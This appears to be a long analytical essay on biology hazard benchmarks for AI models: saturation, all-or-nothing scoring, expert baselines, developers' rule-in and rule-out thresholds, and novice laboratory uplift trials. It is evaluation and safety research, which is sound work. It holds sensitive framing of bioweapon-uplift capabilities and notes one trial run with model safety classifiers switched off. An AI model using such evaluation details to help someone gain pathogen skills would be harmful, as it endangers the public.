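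About 500 of the unsolved questions were therefore not shown to be faulty, so testers can't dismiss the last unsolved questions on a test as broken without reading them. The figure comes from image questions on general subjects, so it is evidence that the problem exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is in biology or chemistry tests. Akhtar and colleagues report a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, where many of the tasks that models often failed had marking programs that rejected correct solutions.

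Yuan and colleagues' procedure would also work for hazard tests. They flagged questions that showed any of several warning signs, such as every model failing or most models giving the same answer when the key gave a different one. Five models then voted on each flagged question, and human experts reviewed those the models judged faulty. The experts have to settle each case on the science, because models trained on similar text can share the same misconception.

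Without such an audit, nobody knows where a test's ceiling is. Akhtar and colleagues substitute the highest score any model has achieved. This is practical for comparing 60 tests, but it can't show whether a leading model that scores 94% missed the other 6% of questions because it lacks knowledge or because those questions are faulty.

### Equal steps in score, unequal steps in ability

Consider a test with 60 easy questions, 30 medium ones and 10 hard ones. A model that can answer only the easy questions scores 60%. Learning to answer the medium ones adds 30 percentage points, and learning to answer the hard ones adds 10. The last step may be the greatest gain in ability, but it adds the least to the score because the test has few hard questions.

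Item response theory expresses this with a curve. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). If all the questions are equally difficult and nobody can guess, a model whose ability equals that difficulty scores 50%. Each further unit of ability adds less to the score:

| Ability above the questions' difficulty | Score | Gain from the previous step |
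|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |

On this curve, moving from 95% to 97% takes as much extra ability as moving from 50% to 63%, though the exact figures depend on the curve assumed. A graph of scores over time will therefore flatten near the top even if the models improve at a constant rate. Scores can also flatten because progress has slowed, and a saturated test can't show which is the cause.

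*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a working paper on the economics of AI testing, builds the same idea into a model of how tests age. It assumes that a question best separates the top AI models when its difficulty is close to their ability, and works less well if the models have seen it or developers have optimised for it. As AI models improve, more of the useful information comes from the hardest questions, which are the most expensive to write. This result follows from the paper's assumptions, so it explains the pattern but doesn't provide independent evidence for it.

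Yuan and colleagues found that 12 models averaged more than 90% on nearly half of their 23,250 questions. Nearly every model gets the same marks on such questions. The researchers removed these, along with defective questions and ones that models could answer without the image. The remaining 31% ranked 27 models in almost the same order as the full set had (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order).

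*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, found that many of the biology tasks it covered also no longer provided much information about current models, although some of the harder ones still did.

### When the experts are no longer the top group

In the tests of 2023 and 2024, human experts were the group expected to score highest. When models outscore them, a test such as GPQA still separates experts from other people, but no human group scores high enough to serve as a reference for the models. If one model scores 85% and another 95%, there are no human scores in that range to help check whether the extra ten points reflect more of the tested ability.

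The questions that models get right and most experts get wrong might require deeper understanding than the rest, but they might also require obscure facts, knowledge of many specialities at once or skill at spotting clues in the answer options. Comparing novices with experts can't show which of these they require, because most of the experts got these questions wrong too.

A model could outscore every expert through breadth alone. Suppose a test covers ten specialities equally, and each expert scores 96% in their own and 56% in the other nine, for a total of 60%. A model that scores 87% in every speciality beats all of them overall, yet it scores lower than the relevant expert in each one. The model's breadth would help an attacker who faces many different problems, but an attacker stuck on a single difficult step would do better with the relevant expert.

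SecureBio and its partners dealt with this in the Virology Capabilities Test by giving experts questions from their own fields, so that a model's score could be described by the share of experts it beat. According to AI Frontiers, GPT-4o beat 53% of the experts, o1 beat 89% and o3 beat 95%. This scale also has a ceiling, because two models that beat every expert get the same percentile however far apart their scores are.

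Some companies judge whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with experts. AI Frontiers warned that some of them had begun to set their thresholds for concern so high that virologists, who have the skills to do serious harm, would score below them.

Testers could build a stronger human reference by giving experts more time or by letting specialists from different fields answer as a team. In the invented example, a team of ten, each answering questions in their own speciality, would score 96% and beat the model. This would raise the human score that models are compared with, but it would be expensive and would help only until a model passed the team as well. It also wouldn't make an easy test better at ranking models. Testers would still need questions hard enough that the best models get many wrong.

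## 2025: select-all questions that put people near zero

In 2025 SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, whose select-all questions cover practical know-how instead of textbook facts. SecureBio wrote two more tests in the same format, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists both among SecureBio's non-public tests.

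### Questions from the laboratory bench

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the virology test was made. Sixty-eight virologists, who averaged almost six years of research experience, contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must work out what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

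That last step affects the known-groups check. If the writers keep only questions that non-experts with a search engine get wrong, other non-experts with a search engine will do badly on them too. So some of the gap between novices and experts on this test comes from how SecureBio chose the questions, though experts still had to do better on them for any gap to appear.

The two later tests contain no images. The molecular biology test covers techniques that an expert panel considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The pathogen test covers practical work with a few human pathogens that a panel considered especially open to misuse, so it comes closest to the danger that hazard tests are meant to detect.

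### What blind guessing earns

Each question in these tests has between four and ten statements, and only the exact set of true ones earns the mark. Someone who tosses a coin for each of m statements succeeds with probability 1/2^m:

| Statements | Chance of a correct answer by blind guessing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

A test's chance level is the average of its questions' chance levels, and the questions with the fewest answer options contribute most to it. If a test had equal numbers of questions with four, five and so on up to ten options, its chance level would be 1.8%, more than twice the 0.8% for a question with the average of seven options.

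If exactly three of the six statements were true in every question, a guesser who noticed this would have only 20 possible answers to choose from and would score 5% instead of 1.6%. Question writers can prevent this by varying the number of true statements.

The low chance level makes some weak test-takers much easier to tell apart. On four-option questions, distinguishing a group that knows 10% of the answers from one that knows 20% took about 640 answers from each group. With six-statement questions, the same formula gives about 220, close to the 196 needed when guessing is impossible. However, this calculation assumes that people either know the answer to a whole question or know nothing about it.

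### What all-or-nothing marking does to the scale

People usually know something about a question without knowing everything. Suppose a test-taker judges each of six statements correctly with probability q, and the judgements are independent. The chance of getting all six right, and so the expected score, is q^6:

| Statements judged correctly | Score | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
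| 50% | 1.6% | |
| 60% | 4.7% | 3 points |
| 70% | 11.8% | 7 points |
| 80% | 26.2% | 14 points |
| 90% | 53.1% | 27 points |
| 100% | 100% | 47 points |

Select-all questions squeeze differences among weak test-takers into a few points and spread out differences among strong ones. This makes them better for comparing strong models than four-option questions near saturation, which squeeze differences at the top. Weak models are still hard to compare, because their scores now sit near a floor set by the marking rule instead of by guessing.

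Select-all scoring also makes progress look more dramatic. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each benchmark ten times. The top score on the virology test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold. If a model had to judge all six independent statements in a question correctly, its score would rise from 10% to 40% when its accuracy on individual statements rose from 68% to 86%. That is still a substantial improvement, since the model would make less than half as many mistakes, but it doesn't mean the model knows four times as much.

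The independence assumption matters a lot here, because someone who understands an experiment will tend to get all its statements right, and someone who doesn't may get several wrong for the same reason. At the extreme, a test-taker who fully understands 21% of the questions and tosses a coin for each statement in the rest will score about 22%, the same as one who judges 78% of the statements correctly throughout. The first person would be very useful on a fifth of the problems, while the second would give mostly sound advice with a mistake or two on the typical problem. Only their answers to the individual statements would show the difference.

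### How far novices stand above guessing

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices without AI averaged 5.1% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the pathogen test, these novices averaged 10.4% and experts averaged 31.0%. Experts averaged 32.5% on the molecular biology test.

Whether 5.1% is above chance depends on how many statements each question had. It is below chance if every question had four, and about three times chance if every question had six. The number of answers is also small. Two participants worked on each of the study's 60 virology questions, so 5.1% represents at most six correct answers out of 120. Blind guessing would produce seven or eight correct answers with four statements per question and about two with six.

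The pathogen result is a little clearer, because 10.4% is above the chance level for any permitted length. But with 40 questions and two participants on each, that is at most about eight correct answers out of 80, and guessing would produce five if every question had four statements. The novices probably did better than guessing on this test, but we can't tell how much better without the distribution of question lengths.

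The novices could beat blind guessing without knowing any biology. By the q^6 formula, a score of 5.1% corresponds to judging 61% of statements correctly, and clues in the wording might account for much of the 11-point advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. One novice who took the pathogen test without AI reported focusing on the answer statements instead of the scenario and eliminating the unlikely ones. Testers could measure how much such clues help by giving people or models the statements without the scenario, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP's answer options.

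More time would probably not have raised the novices' scores much. They had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts, and entered their best answer every half hour. Across the study's tests, the scores of people without AI hardly changed over time. Low effort may partly explain the low scores, since most of those taking the written tests earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers and could stop once they felt they were making no progress.

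The experts' low scores may understate how well they did. A virologist who scores 22% on six-statement questions may be judging about 78% of the statements correctly. The marking rule also affects which test appears to separate novices from experts better. The gap between their scores is 17 points on the virology test and 21 on the pathogen test. Again assuming six independent statements per question, the gap in statements judged correctly is about 17 points on the virology test (61% against 78%) and 14 on the pathogen test (69% against 82%), so the virology test now has the larger gap.

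### Partial credit from edit distance

Zhang and colleagues also marked the answers by edit distance, the number of selections a test-taker would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. A perfect answer has a distance of zero. If statements 1, 3 and 4 are true and someone selects 1, 3 and 5, the distance is two, because they would have to remove 5 and add 4. All-or-nothing marking gives this person a score of zero, the same as someone who got all six statements wrong.

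Edit distance counts misjudged statements, so it falls steadily as knowledge improves. On a six-statement question, a test-taker who judges half the statements correctly has an average distance of 3, and one who judges 60% correctly has an average distance of 2.4. Using the same standard as before (80% power and 5% significance), the number of questions each group has to answer is roughly:

| Statements judged correctly by the two groups | All-or-nothing marking | Edit distance |
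|---|---|---|
| 55% and 60% | 1,550 | 255 |
| 85% and 90% | 160 | 115 |

Near the floor, a test marked with partial credit is as informative as an all-or-nothing test six times as long. Further up, partial credit helps much less, but it is still better than all-or-nothing marking. All-or-nothing marking widens the five-point difference to a 15-point gap in scores, but it also increases random error enough to outweigh the wider gap. The advantage of partial credit shrinks if mistakes within a question tend to occur together.

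Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI had lower edit distances than those without it on all three tests and at every half-hour check, so the difference in the two groups' scores doesn't depend on the strict marking rule.

Edit distance can also make someone who selects nothing look better informed than someone who guesses at random, even when neither knows anything. If only two of six statements are true, selecting nothing gives a distance of two, while tossing a coin for each statement gives an average of three. Testers therefore need to compare each group's distance with that of a blank answer, and to divide by the number of statements if the questions differ in length.

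There is still a case for publishing the strict score. An experiment with three mistakes may well fail again if a researcher corrects only two, so complete answers may be a better guide to practical help. The strict score and the edit distance measure different things, and a developer can calculate both from the same data.

### Models were ahead from the start

GPQA's experts outscored the best models when that test came out, but models had already passed the median virologist by the time the virology test was ready. When SecureBio tested older models, the first to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, about a year before the test was ready. By spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average.

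Scores from that period should be compared with care. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that the developers' own reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. In 2026 SecureBio launched a public dashboard that runs every model under the same settings, partly to make comparisons fair and partly to detect when a test saturates.

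In April 2026, SecureBio assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0% on the virology test, 56.2% on the molecular biology test and 64.7% on the pathogen test, outscoring every expert who had taken part in each. SecureBio also gave it World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions with written answers on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model scored 53.2%, above every expert except one who had answered just two questions.

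SecureBio reports margins of 0.6 points or less for these scores, but those margins reflect only the variation between repeated runs, not the variation that comes from which questions the virologists happened to write. For a score near 52% on 322 questions, the choice of questions alone could produce a standard error of 2.8 points, so a small lead over another model may not reflect a real difference in ability.

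Refusals also make the models harder to rank. The GPT-5.5 version refused almost none of the select-all questions, but Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the pathogen test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Those questions may have been easier than the ones they refused, so these figures don't show which of the three models knows most about pathogens.

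### Individual experts and groups of experts

The virology test's answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying this consensus, while leading models are surprisingly good at it, perhaps because their training text contains the views of so many specialists. If so, a group of experts is the natural human comparison for a model. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has funded SecureBio to compare models with virologists working together.

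A rough calculation suggests that a group of virologists could outscore the GPT-5.5 version. If five virologists each judged 78% of statements correctly, made unrelated mistakes and voted on every statement, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The group would then score about 63% on six-statement questions, compared with the GPT-5.5 version's 52%. Real virologists share training and misconceptions, so a real group would gain less from voting, though it might also gain something from discussion.

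### How much room is left

Passing the experts did not bring models to the top of the scale. The highest recent scores are:

| Test | Expert average | Recent high score | Points below 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.2% | 55.8% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 44 |
| Molecular biology | 32.5% | about 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026) | 40 |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5 pre-release, April 2026) | 35 |

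The molecular biology figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which also reports that the model scored about 54% on the virology test. The table leaves out models that refused a large part of a test.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and counts refusals as failures. OpenAI also gives an upper limit of 63.1%, which counts every refusal as a success. SecureBio drops refused questions, which would give about 60%. The choice of method changes the score by up to seven points, more than the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra when refusals count as failures.

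Some answer keys are probably wrong, which leaves less room for improvement than the table shows. All-or-nothing marking magnifies these errors, because one wrongly marked statement makes a flawless test-taker fail the whole question. If each statement independently has a probability e of being wrong in the key, the ceiling on six-statement questions is (1 − e)^6. That is 94% if 1% of statements are wrong in the key, 89% if 2% are and 74% if 5% are. On an ordinary four-option test, errors in 5% of the keys would leave the ceiling at 95%.

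This bears on the dispute over whether the virology test was already saturated in 2025. Ho and Berg thought it implausible that about half the questions were faulty. With six statements per question, errors in only about 11% of the statements would make half the questions faulty. That is more plausible, though still a high error rate for a test that other experts had reviewed. Later scores support Ho and Berg anyway, since models went from 44% to 56%, which would have been very unlikely if 44% had been the ceiling.

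SecureBio has noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the experts' answer key. These are the obvious ones to recheck, but asking more virologists may not settle them if models are now more accurate than virologists on those points. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) said that tests beyond human expert performance would require a new set of tools. An experiment is the most convincing way to settle a disputed laboratory question, but experiments are slow and expensive, and for some of the pathogens concerned, nobody should run one just to correct an answer key.

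## What developers could conclude from a high score, from 2025 on

For a couple of years, AI companies argued that their models were safe to release because they couldn't do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the companies implicitly relied on low test scores to support this argument. When models began to score well, developers could no longer rely on low scores and had to decide what a high score proved.

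### Why a fail proves more than a pass

Li and colleagues had argued that a low score on WMDP suggests a model is harmless, but that a high score does not necessarily mean it is dangerous. Ho and Berg took the same view of the tests they reviewed. An easy hazard test covers material that a dangerous model would have to know, but a harmless model may know it too.

Bayes' rule makes the asymmetry precise:

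odds of danger after the result = odds before × P(result if dangerous)/P(result if harmless).

If dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to score 95%, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a score of 95% doesn't change the odds that a model is dangerous.

Suppose a tester initially gives a model a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. With invented pass rates, the results would change that estimate as follows:

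| Test | Harmless models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, while few models pass | 20% | 95% | 0.7% | 35% |
| Same test, once nearly all pass | 90% | 95% | 5% | 11% |
| Much harder test | 2% | 30% | 7% | 63% |

While few models pass the easy test, a model that fails has only an estimated 0.7% chance of being dangerous. As models improve in general, harmless ones pass too, and a pass then raises the estimate only from 10% to 11%. That is still about fifteen times the estimate for an earlier model that failed. A company whose last model failed and whose new one passes has therefore lost most of its evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger.

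A high score on the much harder test is good evidence of danger, but a low score is poor evidence of safety, because most models that are dangerous would also fail it. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model's release, Anthropic calls tests meant to show safety "rule-out" evaluations and tests meant to show danger "rule-in" evaluations. Most of its evaluations are rule-out evaluations, and Anthropic stresses that scoring above a rule-out threshold does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

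Nobody knows the pass rates, because nobody has a set of models already proven dangerous or harmless. The calculation shows which way a result should move an estimate, but how far is a matter of judgement.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it explained that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, though it had not determined whether it was.

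That was enough to require stronger protections under the company's policy. As Anthropic described it, the policy applies them to a model that reaches the threshold and also to one that the company hasn't yet found to be far enough below it. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below. Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some of the outside experts who tested it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

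Claude Sonnet 4, evaluated alongside Opus 4, improved less and did not approach the threshold, so Anthropic could still rule out that it had crossed it. Anthropic also observed that determining whether a model has crossed the threshold takes longer when the model is close to it. This follows from the likelihoods, since a model just below the threshold and one just above it will get similar scores. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

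OpenAI faced the same problem in July with ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, run code and operate a browser. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it classed the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help. It argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several minor improvements could together put a model over it.

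OpenAI compared its models with people on three automated tests:

| Test | Human scores | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average 40% | All above 40%, including GPT-4o |
| Errors in laboratory protocols, 108 written answers | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | All below 42% |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | All above 63%, none above 80% |

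On each test, the models either all scored above or all scored below each human score. Checking whether a model had beaten the experts therefore could not distinguish the agent from models that OpenAI had not classed as High. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), an outside review of the system card, likewise concluded that the agent performed much like o3.

SecureBio looked for differences by giving the agent questions that o3 usually got wrong. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent did no better than o3. On ten questions from World Class Biology that depended on a thorough literature search, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get at least four right only about one time in twenty, but these questions favoured a model built for searching. The result is modest evidence that the agent improved on o3, and it doesn't show that a novice could use the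 agent to do serious harm.

OpenAI gave the same precautionary reason for treating GPT-5 as High. In 2026, it instead based the High classification of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with extra training in biology, on test results. OpenAI reported that the model met the threshold for High on its biological and chemical evaluations and fell below the threshold for Critical, the next level. The uncertainty was now about whether the model had reached Critical rather than High.

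### What developers relied on in 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic was mainly testing for ASL-4, which in biology concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The Opus 4.6 system card reported that the automated biology tests for this level were largely saturated and no longer helped to rule out ASL-4. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower thresholds on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks. Anthropic had already dropped tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated, and kept some ASL-3 tests mostly to compare new models with old ones.

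Anthropic relied instead on expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and on uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. It concluded that Opus 4.6 did not need ASL-4 protections, but warned that the margin for ruling out that need was narrowing.

Anthropic seems to call a test saturated once a model has passed the threshold for ruling out a dangerous capability, even if scores could still rise a lot. Ho and Berg used the word only for tests on which scores could hardly rise further, which probably explains why they and Anthropic disagreed about the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. A test that is no longer useful for ruling out a capability may still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI, for example, still reported GPT-6 Astra's score on the virology test in September 2026.

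In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a commentary on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3, but argued that formal tests no longer revealed much and that the decision rested on ad hoc judgement. An overall judgement can draw on more evidence than any single threshold, but outsiders can't tell beforehand what result would have changed the decision.

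Anthropic has since moved further in this direction. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

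When a developer accepts that a model has dangerous capabilities, the case for releasing it has to rest on its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A biology test can help show whether such safeguards are needed, but not whether an attacker could get around them.

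### Thresholds as on-off alarms

Three Claude models show how little a threshold reveals about the models that pass it. These are their scores on some of the biology tests in the Opus 4.6 system card:

| Test | Reference score | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% (expert average) | 39.7% | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| Creative biology questions | 14% (biology PhDs, on some of the questions) | 48.8% | 52.4% | 60.3% |
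| Long virology tasks, first set | 80% (rule-in threshold) | 89% | 84.5% | 79% |
| Long virology tasks, second set | 80% (rule-in threshold) | 88% | 91.2% | 90% |

Anthropic set its threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test at the expert average of 22.1%. All three models scored far above it, so the threshold does not distinguish between them. Their scores differ, but no one has established what a model scoring 48% could do for an attacker that a model scoring 40% could not.

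Anthropic said it didn't know where to set a passing score for the creative biology questions, so it used them only as a weak sign of whether new models were getting substantially better. It also warned that comparing each model with the one before can hide when models cross an important threshold, because every step looks small. OpenAI had addressed this problem for ChatGPT agent by considering several steps together.

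The long virology tasks have two thresholds. A score below 50% rules out the ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and a score in between means more evaluation is needed. Two thresholds are more informative than one, but they still don't distinguish between models that score above 80%. Opus 4.6 scored lowest of the three models on the first set, although Anthropic considers it the strongest in biology, so these scores are evidently a poor guide to which of the three is best.

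When a threshold is near the ceiling, the scores that reach it have little room to differ. If a developer sets the threshold at 95% on a test of 100 questions, two models that both reach it can differ by at most five points, or by less if some of the answer keys are wrong. A model with a true score of 93% would reach the threshold in about 29% of such tests, and one with a true score of 97% would miss it in about 8%.

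A threshold can even be higher than the maximum possible score. In Anthropic's trial of how well people could plan to acquire a bioweapon with Claude Opus 4's help, one threshold was a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet, who scored 25%. Ho and Berg pointed out that this seemed to require a score of 125%. If scores stopped at 100%, no result could reach the threshold, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

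### Whether a high score justifies costly measures

Developers can treat a saturated test as reason enough for precautions. Suppose safeguards cost one unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if the model is dangerous. They are then worth having once the chance of danger exceeds 5%. In the earlier example, that chance was 0.7% for the model that failed the easy test and 11% for the model that passed. The safeguards are therefore worth their cost only for the model that passed, even though passing was very weak evidence of danger.

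The safeguards companies have chosen are also fairly cheap to run and easy to undo. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add moderate computing costs and to block legitimate requests only in a narrow range of cases. A developer that waited for definitive evidence could end up acting only after someone had caused harm. Fortune (2025) quoted one of the people behind ChatGPT agent's safeguards as believing that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from an organisation that works on nuclear and biological security, lists OpenAI's decision among the best practices for other developers. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified too.

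However, this reasoning depends on the 10% starting estimate, which didn't come from the test. If the tester had started at 2%, a pass would have raised the estimate only to 2.1%, and the same safeguards would not have been worthwhile. A policy of taking precautions whenever a model beats the human average would also have applied to GPT-4o, which beat it on OpenAI's virology troubleshooting test. Once every new model beats the average, doing so no longer helps a developer decide when to take a more drastic step, such as withholding a model. Saturation is therefore a good reason for modest, reversible safeguards but a poor one for drastic measures.

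Critics of those expensive measures can argue that developers should first write harder tests, because existing ones leave out many obstacles a real attacker would meet. Ho and Berg discuss two that sceptics emphasise: manual skill that comes only from doing experiments, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI found that it could greatly speed up research, but also that it gave wrong details that could set back even semi-experienced people by months. Restrictions that burden many legitimate researchers should rest on evidence that would persuade a sceptic. Developers could agree beforehand on a test demanding enough that a pass would justify the restrictions. In the invented example, a pass on the much harder test raises the estimated chance of danger to 63%.

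But a company that waited for a model to pass before adding safeguards would release most dangerous models without protection, because 70% of dangerous models fail that test. Harder tests also take time to write, and models already outscored the median virologist by the time SecureBio's virology test was ready. Ho and Berg themselves object to the sceptics that many people already have access to laboratories, and that experts don't treat manual skill as clearly more important than other obstacles. They support both harder evaluations and Anthropic's precautions. The two are compatible because a developer can adopt cheap safeguards when it can no longer rule out danger and use harder tests to decide whether to go further.

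A more radical proposal is to replace written tests with trials in which people try to do the work. Both companies define their thresholds by what a model would enable people to do, and a trial measures this more directly than written questions do. A model may answer virology questions very well and still be no use to a novice. If so, novices with the model will do no better in the trial than novices with only the internet. This comparison also accounts for what people could have found without AI. Ho and Berg thought that answering the sceptics would probably require trials with physical laboratory work.

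Trials are also expensive and slow. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Ho and Berg add that a trial may exaggerate the danger if the task is too simple or if the organisers provide a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It may also understate the danger, because a real attacker could work longer and with more determination than a paid volunteer.

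Trials need thresholds as well. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts use a model to write a long virology protocol, and graders count the critical failures in it. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 failures out of 18 as an important sign of increased capability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered this to 1.8, which it considered more representative of how hard it is to put a protocol into practice. That may be right, but it means a model has to be much more helpful before it reaches the threshold. The change didn't affect the decision on Opus 4.6, since the group using it averaged 6.6, above both thresholds. Comparisons with earlier models are uncertain because Anthropic gave participants two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6.

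A developer that relies on trials still needs some written tests on which its models do not score near the ceiling. Because trials take so long, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Opus 4.6 and used automated tests to check that the released version had comparable capabilities. Tests on which both versions score near the ceiling are badly suited to this comparison.

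## 2025 and 2026: novice trials with too many failures or too many successes

An uplift trial needs a task on which both the group with AI and the group with only the internet could do noticeably better or worse. If nearly everyone fails, or nearly everyone succeeds, the two groups will have similar results however much the AI helped.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices work in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could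 use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The trial ran for 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. They worked on five tasks that together approximate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though Active Site used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

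The main outcome, which Active Site had registered in advance, was success at all three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI and five without achieved it. The table includes some rates worked out from the published ratios and differences:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 | 0.33 |
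| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 | 0.29 |
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.76 |

The P-values come from one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit from AI. None is below 0.05.

### Why the trial could easily miss a doubling

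Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the three central tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

The plan's estimates of success without AI were 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production. Only the cell culture estimate was close. Active Site also surveyed experts, who predicted that 12% would complete the full sequence, and experienced forecasters, who predicted 27%. Both predictions were also too high. Requiring success at all three tasks lowered the scores further, much as a select-all question gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

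The internet group had only five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the internet group's success rate, for a significant result. With success rates this low, the results also depend heavily on a few individuals. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio of success rates from 0.79 to 1.18.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If AI had doubled the odds, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12.3%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the sample-size formula used earlier for guessing, the trial would have needed about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

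A trial of this size would therefore miss a real doubling of the odds nearly two-thirds of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely, having no effect, or making success more than twice as likely. The interval includes the ratio Active Site had planned for, about 2.1.

The interval for the difference between the groups, −9.9 to 6.9 points, is more informative because it excludes the planned improvement of 21.6 points. The AI group's success rate is also fairly well established, with a Wilson interval of about 2% to 13%. The trial provides good evidence that most novices with mid-2025 models could not complete this work in eight weeks, but little evidence about whether AI doubled a small chance of success.

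### The task of middling difficulty

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where about half the internet group succeeded. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

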